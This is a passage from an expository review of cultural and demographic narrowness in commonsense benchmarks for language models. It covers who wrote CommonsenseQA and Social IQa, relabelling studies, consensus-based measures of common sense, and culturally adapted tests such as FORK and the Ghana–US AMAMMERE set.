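It is less clear whether those habits distort the benchmark. When the researchers told the model who had written each question, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. They also trained the model without one writer's questions and tested it on those questions alone. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy fell for two of the top five writers and rose for three, so their questions were not especially hard. But when the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of a writer's questions into the training data, letting the model see how that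 person wrote, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five.

These habits are personal, and the study does not show that they are cultural. A writer might favour certain sentence shapes or often ask about kitchens. But a benchmark with five dominant writers can reflect one person's assumptions as easily as a country's, and the platform's average demographics would not reveal this.

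Where researchers work is also a poor guide to a benchmark's cultural content. Berant, who helped make CommonsenseQA, worked at Tel Aviv University as well as the Allen Institute for AI, but the gold labels include Iowa and West Texas, probably because of ConceptNet and the crowd workers.

### Whose judgements a dataset matches

One can ask whose opinions a dataset's labels resemble instead of who wrote it. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves. The volunteers reported details such as their age, education and ethnicity, and rated 300 items from each of two datasets, Dynahate and Social Chemistry. Dynahate is about hate speech. Social Chemistry is closer to Social IQa, because it records how acceptable people find everyday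 actions such as telling a woman what to do.

For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated the averages with the dataset's own labels, so that 1 would be a perfect match. On Social Chemistry, the correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.65 for Protestant Europe, 0.63 for West and South Asia, 0.54 for African-Islamic countries and 0.45 for Latin America. It was 0.76 for native English speakers and 0.62 for others. For college-educated people it was 0.74, and for people with less than a high school education it was 0.56.

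Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models they studied align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. The country figures do not fit "Western" very well, since the countries the study groups as Confucian scored 0.75, well above Protestant Europe.

Sample size also explains part of the spread. English-speaking countries contributed 8,289 ratings of Social Chemistry items, about 28 per item, while Latin America contributed 281, less than one per item. One rating is a much noisier estimate of a group's opinion than an average of 28, and noise lowers a correlation. If single ratings have a reliability of about 0.5, roughly the level of agreement within the English-speaking group, a group with exactly the same opinions as the English speakers but only one rating per item would score about 0.55 instead of 0.76. The African-Islamic figure is therefore weak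 evidence that opinions differ. Noise does not explain the whole spread, because the Confucian group scored highly with only 528 ratings.

The researchers also say that datasets tend to match their annotators. Social Chemistry described its annotators as largely White, college-educated American women in their thirties. The match holds for country, ethnicity and education, but barely for gender (0.74 for women, 0.73 for men). It fails for age, since people in their thirties scored 0.66 and people in their twenties 0.74.

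The researchers deliberately picked items on which people were likely to disagree, so the figures apply to disputed cases and would probably be higher for typical ones. They also asked for opinions about conduct, and nobody has shown that questions about muffin pans or lost luggage would divide people in the same way.

### The pool after Mechanical Turk

According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, so nobody can now survey the worker pool that wrote these benchmarks. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the competitors that had been taking work from it.

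By then many answers on the platform probably did not come from people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, with about 50 US participants on each, all with high approval ratings. Its detection methods flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants as using a language model, compared with 8% on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. The samples are small and the detection methods are imperfect, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

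*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Writing benchmark items is open-ended work, so this figure is probably more relevant than the 8%. If a worker pastes in a model's answer, the gold label reflects the model's assumptions, and a later model can score well by agreeing with an earlier one. The seven commonsense sets in the audit are older than ChatGPT, so this problem largely doesn't affect them.

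Bad data is expensive, which gives researchers a reason to screen workers more strictly, and some kinds of screening narrow the pool again. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) accepted only Prolific workers in the United States or Britain who spoke English as a first language and had attended some college. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 people through Cloud Research Connect, all in the United States. These last two are text-labelling projects, and two projects don't show how common such country filters are, but either filter would exclude most of the world if a maker of commonsense questions used it.

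Hiring annotators abroad does not solve the problem by itself. In *Discipline and Label* (2024), Smart, Wang and colleagues argue that most data annotation workers already live in the Global South, but that clients in Western countries write the instructions and choose the categories, which workers seldom have a way to question. The paper is theoretical, draws on other people's fieldwork, and concerns the annotation industry as a whole. On a commonsense benchmark, a worker in Nairobi whose pay depends on matching the expected answer would have good reason to give the American one.

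### From narrow benchmarks to harm

Kraft and colleagues argue that narrow benchmarks harm people by rewarding developers for building models that serve a privileged few. Their argument holds only if the benchmarks are narrow, developers optimize for them, models treat one culture as the default as a result, and people elsewhere get worse service.

The evidence for narrowness is good for encyclopedic sets, which mention the United States and Britain far more than anywhere else. For commonsense sets, the evidence comes from the crowdworker pools they used and from individual items, such as those about Iowa and tacos. Only a test with people from other places can show how many items have the wrong answer for them.

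Developers plausibly optimize for these benchmarks, but the audit does not test whether they do. Kraft and colleagues point out that a high score brings a researcher visibility and credibility. Their count of 40 model reports shows that developers publish scores on these benchmarks, but a developer can run a benchmark after training and change nothing. Proof would require records of which scores led a company to choose one version of a model over another. The benchmarks' influence is clearer for older and smaller models such as BERT, which researchers trained directly on the questions in CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

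Researchers have measured cultural defaults in particular models, but these defaults can have sources other than benchmarks. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (2025), Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues write that models consistently do better on questions specific to the United States. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They trace what a model knows mainly to pretraining, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Most of that text comes from the web, which leaves out people with little or no internet access, about 37% of the world's population. Later training on people's preferences can favour some of this knowledge over the rest. If this is right, a model might assume American customs even if Ghanaians had written every benchmark.

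A result from Santy and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 without giving it any examples, and its judgements on Social Chemistry items correlated at 0.74 with ratings from English-speaking countries, almost as strongly as the dataset's own labels did. For Delphi, a 2021 model built for moral judgements, the correlation was 0.61. General training on web text seems to be enough to produce the pattern, although GPT-4's training text may have included Social Chemistry.

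A fair test would develop two copies of the same pretrained model, one against a mostly American benchmark and the other against a benchmark written in many countries. None of these researchers ran such a test. Both explanations could be true, for example if developers choose training text partly because it raises their benchmark scores.

The evidence on users is thinnest. Mihalcea and colleagues illustrate the harm with short invented stories. In one, a woman who sells African bath sponges online searches for "sponge" and finds only one picture in a hundred that looks like hers. Santy and colleagues imagine Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is, working better for an American than for an Indian. In their data, its scores correlated at 0.33 with ratings from English-speaking countries and at 0.20 with ratings from West and South Asia. This fits their example, but the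 second figure rests on 116 ratings and is not statistically significant, and the scores did not match either group's ratings well. Neither paper measures what happened to people who relied on a model's answer.

A narrow benchmark can also do harm without influencing any model, if someone trusts its score too widely. In another story by Mihalcea and colleagues, a developer brings a teaching tool to Indian villages after testing it only with measures designed for Western styles of learning, and the tool fails. Similarly, a company that launches a product in Chennai after seeing a high score on Social IQa has learned very little about how the model handles social life there. This harm can occur whether a model's defaults come from benchmarks or from pretraining. Better benchmarks would expose the model's weaknesses in such a case, but fixing them might still take different training data.

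## Checking the answers against larger groups of people

The most direct way to check a gold label is to ask new people the question and count how many choose the recorded answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, did this for nine benchmarks of human-like reasoning. These included Social IQa and tests of whether a remark is ironic, an act is morally permissible or a text is a dark joke. The researchers drew 30 items at random from each benchmark and recruited 117 people through Prolific, who gave 2,685 responses.

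For most tasks with several options, participants dragged a slider for each option to show how far they agreed with it, and another to show how confident they were, instead of picking one. Ying and colleagues counted the option a participant rated highest as that participant's answer. These answers matched the gold label 69.7% of the time, averaged over the nine sets. The match was best for simple ethical questions, at 88%, and worst for judging whether a comment is supportive, at 45%. Ying and colleagues describe 45% as below chance, but that task has three possible labels, so guessing would get 33%.

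### Four human scores for Social IQa

For Social IQa the match was 68%, compared with the 84–87% that Sap and colleagues reported in 2019. Differences between the two checks could explain much of the gap, though it might also suggest that many of the labels are wrong.

One difference is that participants rated each answer on a slider instead of choosing one. In one Social IQa item, Jan searches the house at night because she is scared a robber could be there, and the question asks why. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" (the gold label) and "secure". Most participants rated all three as highly likely, which is reasonable because they are all reasons to search a house. But someone who gives "be safe" 95 and the gold label 93 counts as disagreeing with the benchmark. A worker who has to choose one option will look for the one the question writer probably had in mind, and here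 the gold label nearly repeats the question.

The researchers may also have scored answers differently. Ying and colleagues scored each person separately. Sap and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged individual scores or scored the majority vote of their three workers. If each person independently picks the gold label 68% of the time, a majority of three picks it about 76% of the time and a majority of five about 81%. Voting alone could therefore account for around half of the gap. It would account for less if people disagree mainly on a few questions, because voting does not help much when most people reject the gold label.

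The new sample is also small. Ying and colleagues collected 180 responses for Social IQa, six per item, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way. The true margin is wider because the 30 items are only a sample of 37,588. They do not report where their participants lived, so readers cannot tell whether the group differed from the 2019 workers.

Another study helps to separate these explanations. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had Prolific workers judge 125 items from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA in two ways. In one task, workers saw the whole question and chose the best option. Each question got five votes, and five more if no option led by at least two. The majority vote matched the gold label on over 87% of questions in each dataset. Prolific workers therefore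 did about as well as the Mechanical Turk workers when the task was the same, which suggests that the change of platform explains little.

In the other task, people saw a question with only one of its options and rated how plausible that answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one option of the same question. Each option got five ratings, for a total of 5,000. The option with the highest average rating differed from the gold label in 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%) in each dataset.

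| Year and platform | What people did on Social IQa | What the researchers counted | Match with the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Mechanical Turk | Chose one of three options | Not specified | 84–87% |
| 2024, Prolific | Chose one of three options | Majority of five to ten votes | Over 87% |
| 2024, Prolific | Rated one option without seeing the others | Option with the highest average of five ratings | 78% |
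| 2025, Prolific | Moved a slider for each option | Each person's highest-rated option | 68% |

People match the labels best when they do the same task as the original workers. A high human score on a multiple-choice benchmark therefore shows that people can find the intended answer among the options, but not that they would think the other options unlikely in ordinary life.

### How many labels are bad?

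The 22.4% figure overstates the number of bad labels. In one Social IQa item, Ash has redeemed themselves by retaking a test they failed, and the question is how Ash will feel. "Proud" had the highest average rating at 4.8, followed by "relieved" at 4.2 and "accomplished" at 3.6, but "proud" is not the gold label. However, individual ratings for "accomplished" ranged from 2 to 5, and all three are normal ways to feel after passing a test, so a different five people could easily have put "relieved" first.

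When people voted after seeing all the options, they still sided with the gold label on about 70% of the flagged questions, where the ratings and the gold label disagree. The votes and the ratings both contradict the label on only about 7% of all the questions, which is a more cautious estimate of how many labels the raters would not support.

Palta and colleagues also read the flagged questions to find out what was wrong with them. The most common faults were ambiguity and answer options that did not fit the question. Most questions in a random sample of the same number of unflagged ones had no prominent fault. The researchers do not say whether the readers knew which questions were flagged, so the readers' expectations may have influenced the comparison.

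The disputed questions can change how models rank. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 matched the gold label on 90% of the unflagged Social IQa questions and 54% of the flagged ones. Yi 9B, a small open model of the same period, scored 91% and 73%. Yi 9B led GPT-4 by about five points over all the questions, but most of that lead came from fewer than 30 questions whose answers people dispute.

### Error, disagreement and difference

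New raters may reject a gold label because the item contains an error, because people in their group disagree with each other, or because their group differs from the one that wrote the item.

An error is a fault that people anywhere would recognize once they read the item carefully. In one Social IQa item, Skylar goes back to check whether the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster". None of them answers the question, and asking people in another country would not help, so the only remedy is to rewrite or delete the item.

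Disagreement inside one group means that people with the same background understand the question and still give different answers, as with Ash's feelings, so any single gold label is wrong for some of them. Ying and colleagues recommend recording the whole spread of answers and testing whether a model's answers are spread in the same way. They also want benchmark makers to keep such questions, which a majority vote tends to throw out. They caution that a spread can also come from a confusing question. Confidence ratings help a little in distinguishing confusion from real disagreement. On some of the irony items, participants confidently chose answers at both ends of the slider, which looks more like two readings of the same remark than like guessing.

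Groups differ on an item when most people within each group agree on an answer, but the answer varies from group to group. For example, one group may expect soup before the main dish and another after it. An item like this needs a separate gold label for each group, or a question that names the group.

A difference between groups can look like agreement everywhere or disagreement everywhere, depending on who is sampled. Suppose that 95% of people in one country choose answer X and only 10% in another do. A researcher who samples only the first country will find about 95% agreement and conclude that the label is sound. Recruiting ten times as many people there will only make that estimate more precise. If the researcher instead samples both countries equally but does not record where each person lives, X gets about 52.5%, and the question seems to divide people everywhere. To detect a difference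 between groups, a study has to recruit enough people from each group and analyze their answers separately.

Palta and colleagues could not do this, because they accepted only raters who were located in the United States, had English as their primary language and held at least an undergraduate degree. They acknowledge that this limits them to a "US-centric angle of uncertainty". One of their flagged CommonsenseQA items asks in which regions of a town you would have found a dime store. Their objection is that two of the options, "old movie" and "past", are not regions of a town. A reader from outside North America would probably raise another objection first, which is that they have no idea what a dime store is. (It is an old American name for a cheap general shop.)

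Another flagged item asks what people are likely to do when an unexpected decent outcome occurs. The researchers found no prominent fault in it and attributed such cases to noise in the ratings. Only two of the five options, "thank god" and "talk to each other", are sensible. How often people choose the first surely depends on how religious they are. The item could therefore reflect noise, disagreement among Americans, or a difference between religious and secular communities, and five American ratings per option are not enough to tell which.

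### Measuring agreement without a gold label

The studies so far compare people's answers with a label that someone else chose. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) uses no such label and measures how much people agree with one another. It uses 4,407 short English statements from seven sources, including news stories, political campaign emails and books of aphorisms. Another 1,278 statements came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, the databases used to build CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

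The final sample was 2,046 raters recruited on Mechanical Turk in September 2022. Each rated 50 randomly chosen statements, so every statement got about 23 ratings. For each statement, raters said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

Each statement then gets three scores between 0 and 1. Let *d* be the share of raters who agree with it.

- Consensus measures how close the raters are to unanimity: *c* = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|. It is 0 if they split evenly and 1 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees.
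- Awareness, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predicted what the majority thinks.
- Commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two: *m* = √(*c* × *a*).

Of the 22 people who rated the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed, so *d* is 0.864 and consensus is 2 × 0.364, or 0.73. Since 21 of the 22 expected most people to agree, awareness is 0.95. Commonsensicality is therefore √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83.

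Because the two parts are combined with a geometric mean, a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. Of 21 raters, 12 accepted the statement that showing up is eighty percent of success, so its consensus is only 0.14. Even if all 21 had predicted the majority correctly, the statement would score no more than 0.38, compared with 0.57 under an ordinary average. The statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic scores 0.88.

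The scores for individual statements are rough because they come from only 23 raters. If the population were split evenly on a statement, a random sample of 23 would still lean one way by chance, and the consensus score would average about 0.17 instead of 0.

### Which statements and which people score high

The median statement scored 0.70. Nguyen and colleagues, who reanalyzed the same ratings, found that facts, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church," scored about nine points higher on a scale of 100 than opinions, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love." Statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. Social IQa asks about social life, where even workers on one platform agree less, which may be one reason its raters disagreed more than CommonsenseQA's did in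 the study of plausibility.

People also estimate how many others agree with a statement more accurately on some topics than on others. According to CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from the University of Pennsylvania lab that Watts directs, raters systematically overestimated agreement with statements about religion, but their estimates on technical topics were almost perfect on average.

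Whiting and Watts scored the raters in a similar way. A rater's consensus score is the share of statements on which they sided with the majority, and their awareness score is the share on which they predicted the majority correctly. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a rater who sided with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and predicted it correctly on 42 would score √(0.80 × 0.84), or 0.82. The median rater scored 0.79.

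Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that age, education and political leaning did not significantly influence a person's score. People with greater social perceptiveness, the ability to understand what others are thinking, tended to score higher. This makes sense, since half of the score depends on guessing other people's opinions.

People of different ages, classes or parties could hold different beliefs despite this result, because the score counts how often a person sides with the majority, whatever the statements are. If older raters reject the majority view on one fifth of the statements and younger raters on a different fifth, the two groups have the same average score but disagree on two fifths of the statements. Finding such differences requires comparing the groups' answers to each statement, and with 23 raters per statement, most groups have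 too few raters for that.

Whiting and Watts also measured how much common sense large numbers of people share. They looked for a share p of people who all hold the same share q of beliefs, and called this measure "pq common sense." CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* reports that most of these groups either contain few people or share few beliefs, and concludes that what a person considers common sense is largely individual.

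That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, each rater saw 50 of the 4,407 statements, about 1%, and a statistical model filled in the rest, so the size of the shared sets depends heavily on the model's predictions. Second, sets of shared beliefs shrink quickly even when people agree on nearly everything. If 90% of people accept each of ten unrelated statements, only about 35% accept all ten, and with 50 statements about 0.5% accept them all. A population can therefore have no large set of shared beliefs and still agree strongly on each item that a benchmark might include.

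### Thirty-five language models take the survey

Nguyen and colleagues gave the two questions to 35 language models and compared their answers with those of the Mechanical Turk workers. All but one of the models were released between October 2022, when Google's Flan-T5 family came out, and June 2024. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Most of the models were more than two years old by late 2026, so the results may not hold for their successors.

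In the first test, the researchers treated each model as one more survey respondent and compared it with every human rater on the 50 statements that rater had seen. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, released by the French company Mistral in April 2024, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of March 2024, scored higher than only about a third of them. The models' scores did not correlate significantly with how often users preferred a model's answers to another's on the LMArena website.

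A low score on this test is not necessarily a sign of ignorance, because the majority view on some statements depends on whom the researchers recruit. One statement, taken from a campaign email, is "We should support abortion and woman's right to choose". Half of the raters were Democrats and about a quarter were Republicans, so a model that lost points on this statement could gain them in a sample with a different political balance. Almost all the models scored higher when the researchers counted only statements of fact or statements about the physical world, where who is asked should matter less. People also had a small advantage over the models, because their own votes helped to decide the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tried another method that also counted the models' votes, and report that the results held.

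The second test treated each model as a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70%, the researchers treated this as 70% of an imaginary population saying yes, and calculated consensus and awareness from that figure. For the statement about experience and running a country, 95% of the population simulated with GPT-3.5 (the January 2024 version) agreed, but only 40% expected others to agree. That gives a consensus of 0.90, an awareness of 0.40 and a commonsensicality of 0.60, compared with a commonsensicality of 0.83 among people.

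Across all the statements, scores from the best models (Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B, all released in 2022 or 2023) correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43. When the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' scores correlated with each other at 0.60.

The comparison understates how far the models fell short. Each half has only 11 or 12 raters per statement, so its scores are noisier than those of the full sample, which the researchers used to evaluate the models. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample at 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60), or 0.75. A model that knew exactly what share of the population accepts each statement would then correlate with the full sample at about √0.75, or 0.87. The formula is only approximate for a score like this one, but a model could clearly score higher than 0.60.

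Part of the shortfall is due to how models express uncertainty. Many of them gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1, so their imaginary populations were nearly unanimous on questions that divide real people. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, which reward a model for giving one preferred answer, tend to cause this. That would explain why the scores of OpenAI's models fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A model can give the majority answer and still misjudge how many people disagree, which matters to users who want to know whether a custom is universal or merely common.

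### What a sample from one platform leaves out

Whiting and Watts collected enough answers to measure disagreement among their raters, but only ten of the 2,141 people they recruited, before exclusions, were outside the United States. The final sample had an average age of 44. About 80% were White, and 58% described their social views as liberal. 62% had at least a four-year college degree, while one in ten had no education beyond high school.

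The second survey question adds to the problem by asking what "most other people" would think without specifying which people. An American rater may have pictured neighbours, colleagues or the whole country, but probably not the world's population. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that by "humans" they mean English-speaking workers on Mechanical Turk, and that they don't know how a model's rank would change if they compared it with another group, such as American college students.

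The ratings therefore cannot show which of the near-unanimous statements would get less agreement elsewhere. Analyzing the ten recruits from abroad separately would not have helped, because they came from eight countries.

CSSLab has begun to widen its survey by opening it to the public on a website, and reported more than 100,000 visitors in a single week. Nguyen said in The Daily Pennsylvanian (2024) that what it means for a model to pass a commonsense benchmark "depends on who you're asking". *Quantifying Common Sense*, a student poster by Kim, Cao and colleagues (2024), describes software that offers the site in ten languages, though it names only nine, among them Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The poster lists experiments across regions of the world as future work. The lab's project page includes the 2026 publication of the study on language models but no multi-country results.

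If the researchers publish results from the site, they will have to deal with some weaknesses in its design. Visitors choose to take part, and those who respond to a news story in Bengali may have little in common with other Bengali speakers. The site shows users what percentage of others agreed and lets them change their answers, so only their first answers are independent. The statements are machine-translated from English, and many concern American life. One, from a campaign email, is that Lizzie Fletcher, a member of Congress from Texas, will be an effective leader. Someone in Dhaka could translate that sentence perfectly and still have no opinion on whether it is true.

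*The Global Study of Everyday Norms*, which Eriksson and colleagues published in 2025, was designed from the start to compare societies. It surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024, an average of about 280 per society, using 41 translated questionnaires. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviors are in each of ten situations, on a six-point scale. Because respondents in nearly every society rated every combination, researchers can compare average ratings between societies and see how much ratings vary within each one. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses the survey as its human standard for testing AI models.

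The samples are still demographically narrow. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. The survey's measures of values correlated with nationally representative surveys at between 0.73 and 0.85, which is good evidence that it ranks countries in roughly the right order on those values. It is weaker evidence about the size of the differences, since students in different countries may be more alike than older people in those countries are. The survey also asks about appropriate behavior, not food or everyday objects, so it cannot supply new labels for CommonsenseQA, Social IQa or PIQA. New labels would require people in other countries to answer the benchmark questions themselves.

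## Rewriting questions for a second country: FORK and the Ghana–US test

Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) asked small groups of people in the United States and India the same questions for *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*. They adapted the questions behind ATOMIC, the event database on which Social IQa is based, to six rituals that both countries have: births, coming of age, weddings, funerals, New Year and birthdays. Participants named the important people at each event and described what each one does before it, uses during it and feels afterwards.

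The American participants said a wedding lasts a few hours and has fewer than 100 guests, while the Indian participants said it lasts several days and has several hundred. Funerals lasted a few hours in the American answers and 13 days in the Indian ones. The Americans ranked the bride's mother as the most important person at a wedding after the bride and groom, while the Indians chose the groom's mother.

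These figures come from only 77 responses, 38 of them from India, with as few as five per ritual in each country. Acharya and colleagues describe this as too little for quantitative claims. The Indian group was also unusual, because 17 participants gave Tamil as their native language and only seven gave Hindi, which has many times more native speakers in India. Of the 77, 29 practised Hinduism and four practised Islam. Thirteen days of mourning is a Hindu custom, so a sample with more Indian Muslims would probably have produced a different figure for funerals.

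The study gathered knowledge but did not test any AI system on it. Two later projects turned differences between countries into test items.

### FORK: when does one drink soup?

The food test FORK has 184 questions, each with two possible answers, one that fits the United States and one that fits another country. Palta and Rudinger wrote the questions by hand, drawing on Google searches, blog posts and travel guides. The questions cover eating utensils, tipping and general food customs, and most concern China, Japan, India or the United States.

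Of these, 31 are unspecified questions, which name no country and leave the answerer to assume one, such as "While eating, when does one drink soup?" Another 70 hint at a country, for instance by asking about Cantonese seafood soup, and 83 name a country or a well-known city in it. For the unspecified questions, which have no right answer, the researchers counted how often a model picked the American option.

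They tested seven models released between 2018 and 2021, after training each one further on CommonsenseQA. The table gives the results for five.

| Model | Chose the American answer when no country was named | Right when the question named the US | Right when it named another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| BERT-large | 84% | 92% | 34% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 71% | 77% | 60% |
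| RoBERTa-base | 55% | 38% | 64% |
| DistilBERT | 48% | 69% | 54% |

With two options, guessing gets 50%, so a score far below that requires an explanation other than ignorance. RoBERTa-large got only 16 of the 70 questions about other countries right. The wrong option is always the American one, so the model gave an American answer to the other 54. BERT-large got two of the 25 questions naming China right. Both models had evidently learned to favor American answers, even when the question named a different country.

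The smaller models do not fit this pattern well. RoBERTa-base did better on questions about other countries than on those about the United States. Palta and Rudinger report that the results on questions naming a country were statistically significant for all seven models. But only 13 questions name the United States, and a chi-squared test on the published accuracies shows a clear gap between those questions and the ones naming other countries only for RoBERTa-large and BERT-large. Even that test overstates the evidence, because many FORK questions reuse one template with a different dish or city, so a single misunderstanding can count as several errors.

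Palta and Rudinger suggest that the bias comes from the English text the models were first trained on, much of it written for Americans. It could also come from the later training on CommonsenseQA. They did not test the models without that training, so FORK cannot separate the two possible causes.

### Agreement as evidence of knowledge

FORK's answers came from one researcher's reading, and six colleagues checked them. For the Ghana–US test, Acquaye and colleagues wanted members of each culture to supply the answers. They called the test AMAMMERE, after the Akan word for culture, and defined a correct answer as one that a group's members agree on. That definition comes from cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed for anthropologists in *Culture as Consensus* (1986).

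An anthropologist who asks villagers about local plants has no answer key and does not know which villagers are experts. The theory estimates both the correct answers and each villager's expertise from how much the villagers agree with one another. It assumes that people who know a subject well tend to agree more than people who are guessing. In one supporting study, the anthropologist James Boster led Aguaruna people through manioc gardens and asked them to name each variety. Those who agreed most with their neighbours also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again.

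In the theory, each informant *i* has a competence *Dᵢ*, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. An informant who does not know it guesses among the *L* options. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

*Dᵢ* + (1 − *Dᵢ*)/*L*

so someone with a competence of 0.7 answers 76% of five-option questions correctly. Two informants match if both know the answer, and otherwise match by luck one time in *L*. The probability that informants *i* and *j* match is

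*m* = *DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*)/*L*

The anthropologist can observe *m* and solve for the product *DᵢDⱼ*. With three informants there are three such products, which is enough to find each person's competence without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose the products are 0.72 for A and B, 0.63 for A and C, and 0.56 for B and C. Then A's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.7.

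Once each person's competence is known, the theory weights their vote by it. On a four-option question, one informant with a competence of 0.9 outweighs two with competences of 0.5 who agree on a different answer, whereas a majority vote would favor the two.

The method depends on three assumptions: every question has one correct answer for the whole group, informants answer independently, and each informant is equally competent on all the questions. Romney and colleagues showed how the first assumption can fail, using a survey of 24 people in a Guatemalan town. The informants agreed closely on which of 27 diseases were contagious, and were unanimous on nine. They were not unanimous on any disease when asked which needed hot remedies and which needed cold ones. Romney and colleagues found no single pattern of agreement in the hot and cold answers, and concluded that the townspeople shared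 no coherent set of beliefs about which diseases needed which remedy.

This check would help a benchmark maker, because it can show that a question has no single answer within a country. Acquaye and colleagues adopted the theory's principle but not its calculations. They gave every volunteer an equal vote and required a high level of agreement.

### How a piggy bank became a susu box

Christabel Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, began by picking 200 questions whose recorded answers she expected Ghanaians to reject. She took 77 from CommonsenseQA, 53 from Social IQa and 70 from PIQA. The team then wrote three versions of each question. One names no country and leaves out obvious American or Ghanaian references. The other two are for the United States and Ghana, and indicate the country either explicitly ("in Ghana") or through names and objects. For example, a question about how a family serves its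 Christmas chicken is about the Johnsons in the American version, while the Ghanaian version is about the Owusus and their meal for Bronya, the Ghanaian word for Christmas.

The item that gave the paper its title started as a CommonsenseQA question about saving coins. The American version asks about pennies and the Ghanaian one about pesewas, the coins that make up a cedi. The item then went through three rounds of surveys, with 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers in total. The surveys asked volunteers where they lived and where they had spent most of their childhood, to check that they knew the country they were answering for.

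In the first round, volunteers in each country saw their country's version of the questions and wrote a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Ghanaians contributed "susu box" and Americans "piggy bank". The World Bank's *One Shock Away* describes susu as one of many group savings systems that serve people without access to formal banks. Other answers included "wishing well" and "asanka", a clay bowl that Ghanaian cooks use for grinding. The researchers corrected the grammar and made the answers similar in form, for example by adding "a" or "an", so that a model could not pick the right one by its style.

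In the second round, volunteers rated how likely each answer was, from 1 to 5. The susu box and the piggy bank both averaged 5.0 in their own countries. The researchers combined the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers from each country into a question with four options: a susu box, an asanka, a piggy bank and a wishing well.

In the third round, volunteers saw each question with all four options and chose the one that best fitted their culture. Between four and seven people voted on each question in each country. The researchers showed nobody the same set of questions in more than one round, so people did not vote on answers they had written. They kept a question only if at least 75% of the voters agreed on an answer and that answer also had the highest rating. The vote removed 50 of the 225 questions, which included 25 added in response to feedback from the first round. The remaining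 175, in three versions each, make up the 525 items of AMAMMERE.

The susu box item shows how much the wording of an answer can matter. A susu box and a piggy bank both hold saved coins, and a Ghanaian child could use either. The countries differ in which one people own and what they call it, so a model that recommends a piggy bank to a Ghanaian has given workable advice in unfamiliar terms, while one that recommends an asanka has not. The answers to the chicken question differ more. One Ghanaian answer is to boil the bird, cook it in soup and share the parts according to each person's role in the family, while one American answer is to bake it whole and carve it at the table.

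### How strict was the 75% rule?

The 75% rule is stricter than the bare majority that Social IQa used, and how strict it is depends on the number of voters. An answer needs three votes out of four, or six out of seven. If 70% of people in a country prefer an answer, it passes about 65% of the time with four voters and 33% of the time with seven. More Ghanaians volunteered, so Ghanaian questions generally had more voters, and a Ghanaian custom needed wider support to pass than an American one.

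The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It was 0.78 for the Ghanaians and 0.86 for the Americans. If correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions, two randomly chosen Ghanaians disagreed on about one question in six, and two Americans on about one in ten. Acquaye and colleagues do not specify whether these scores cover all 225 questions or only the 175 that passed, in which case the filter raised them.

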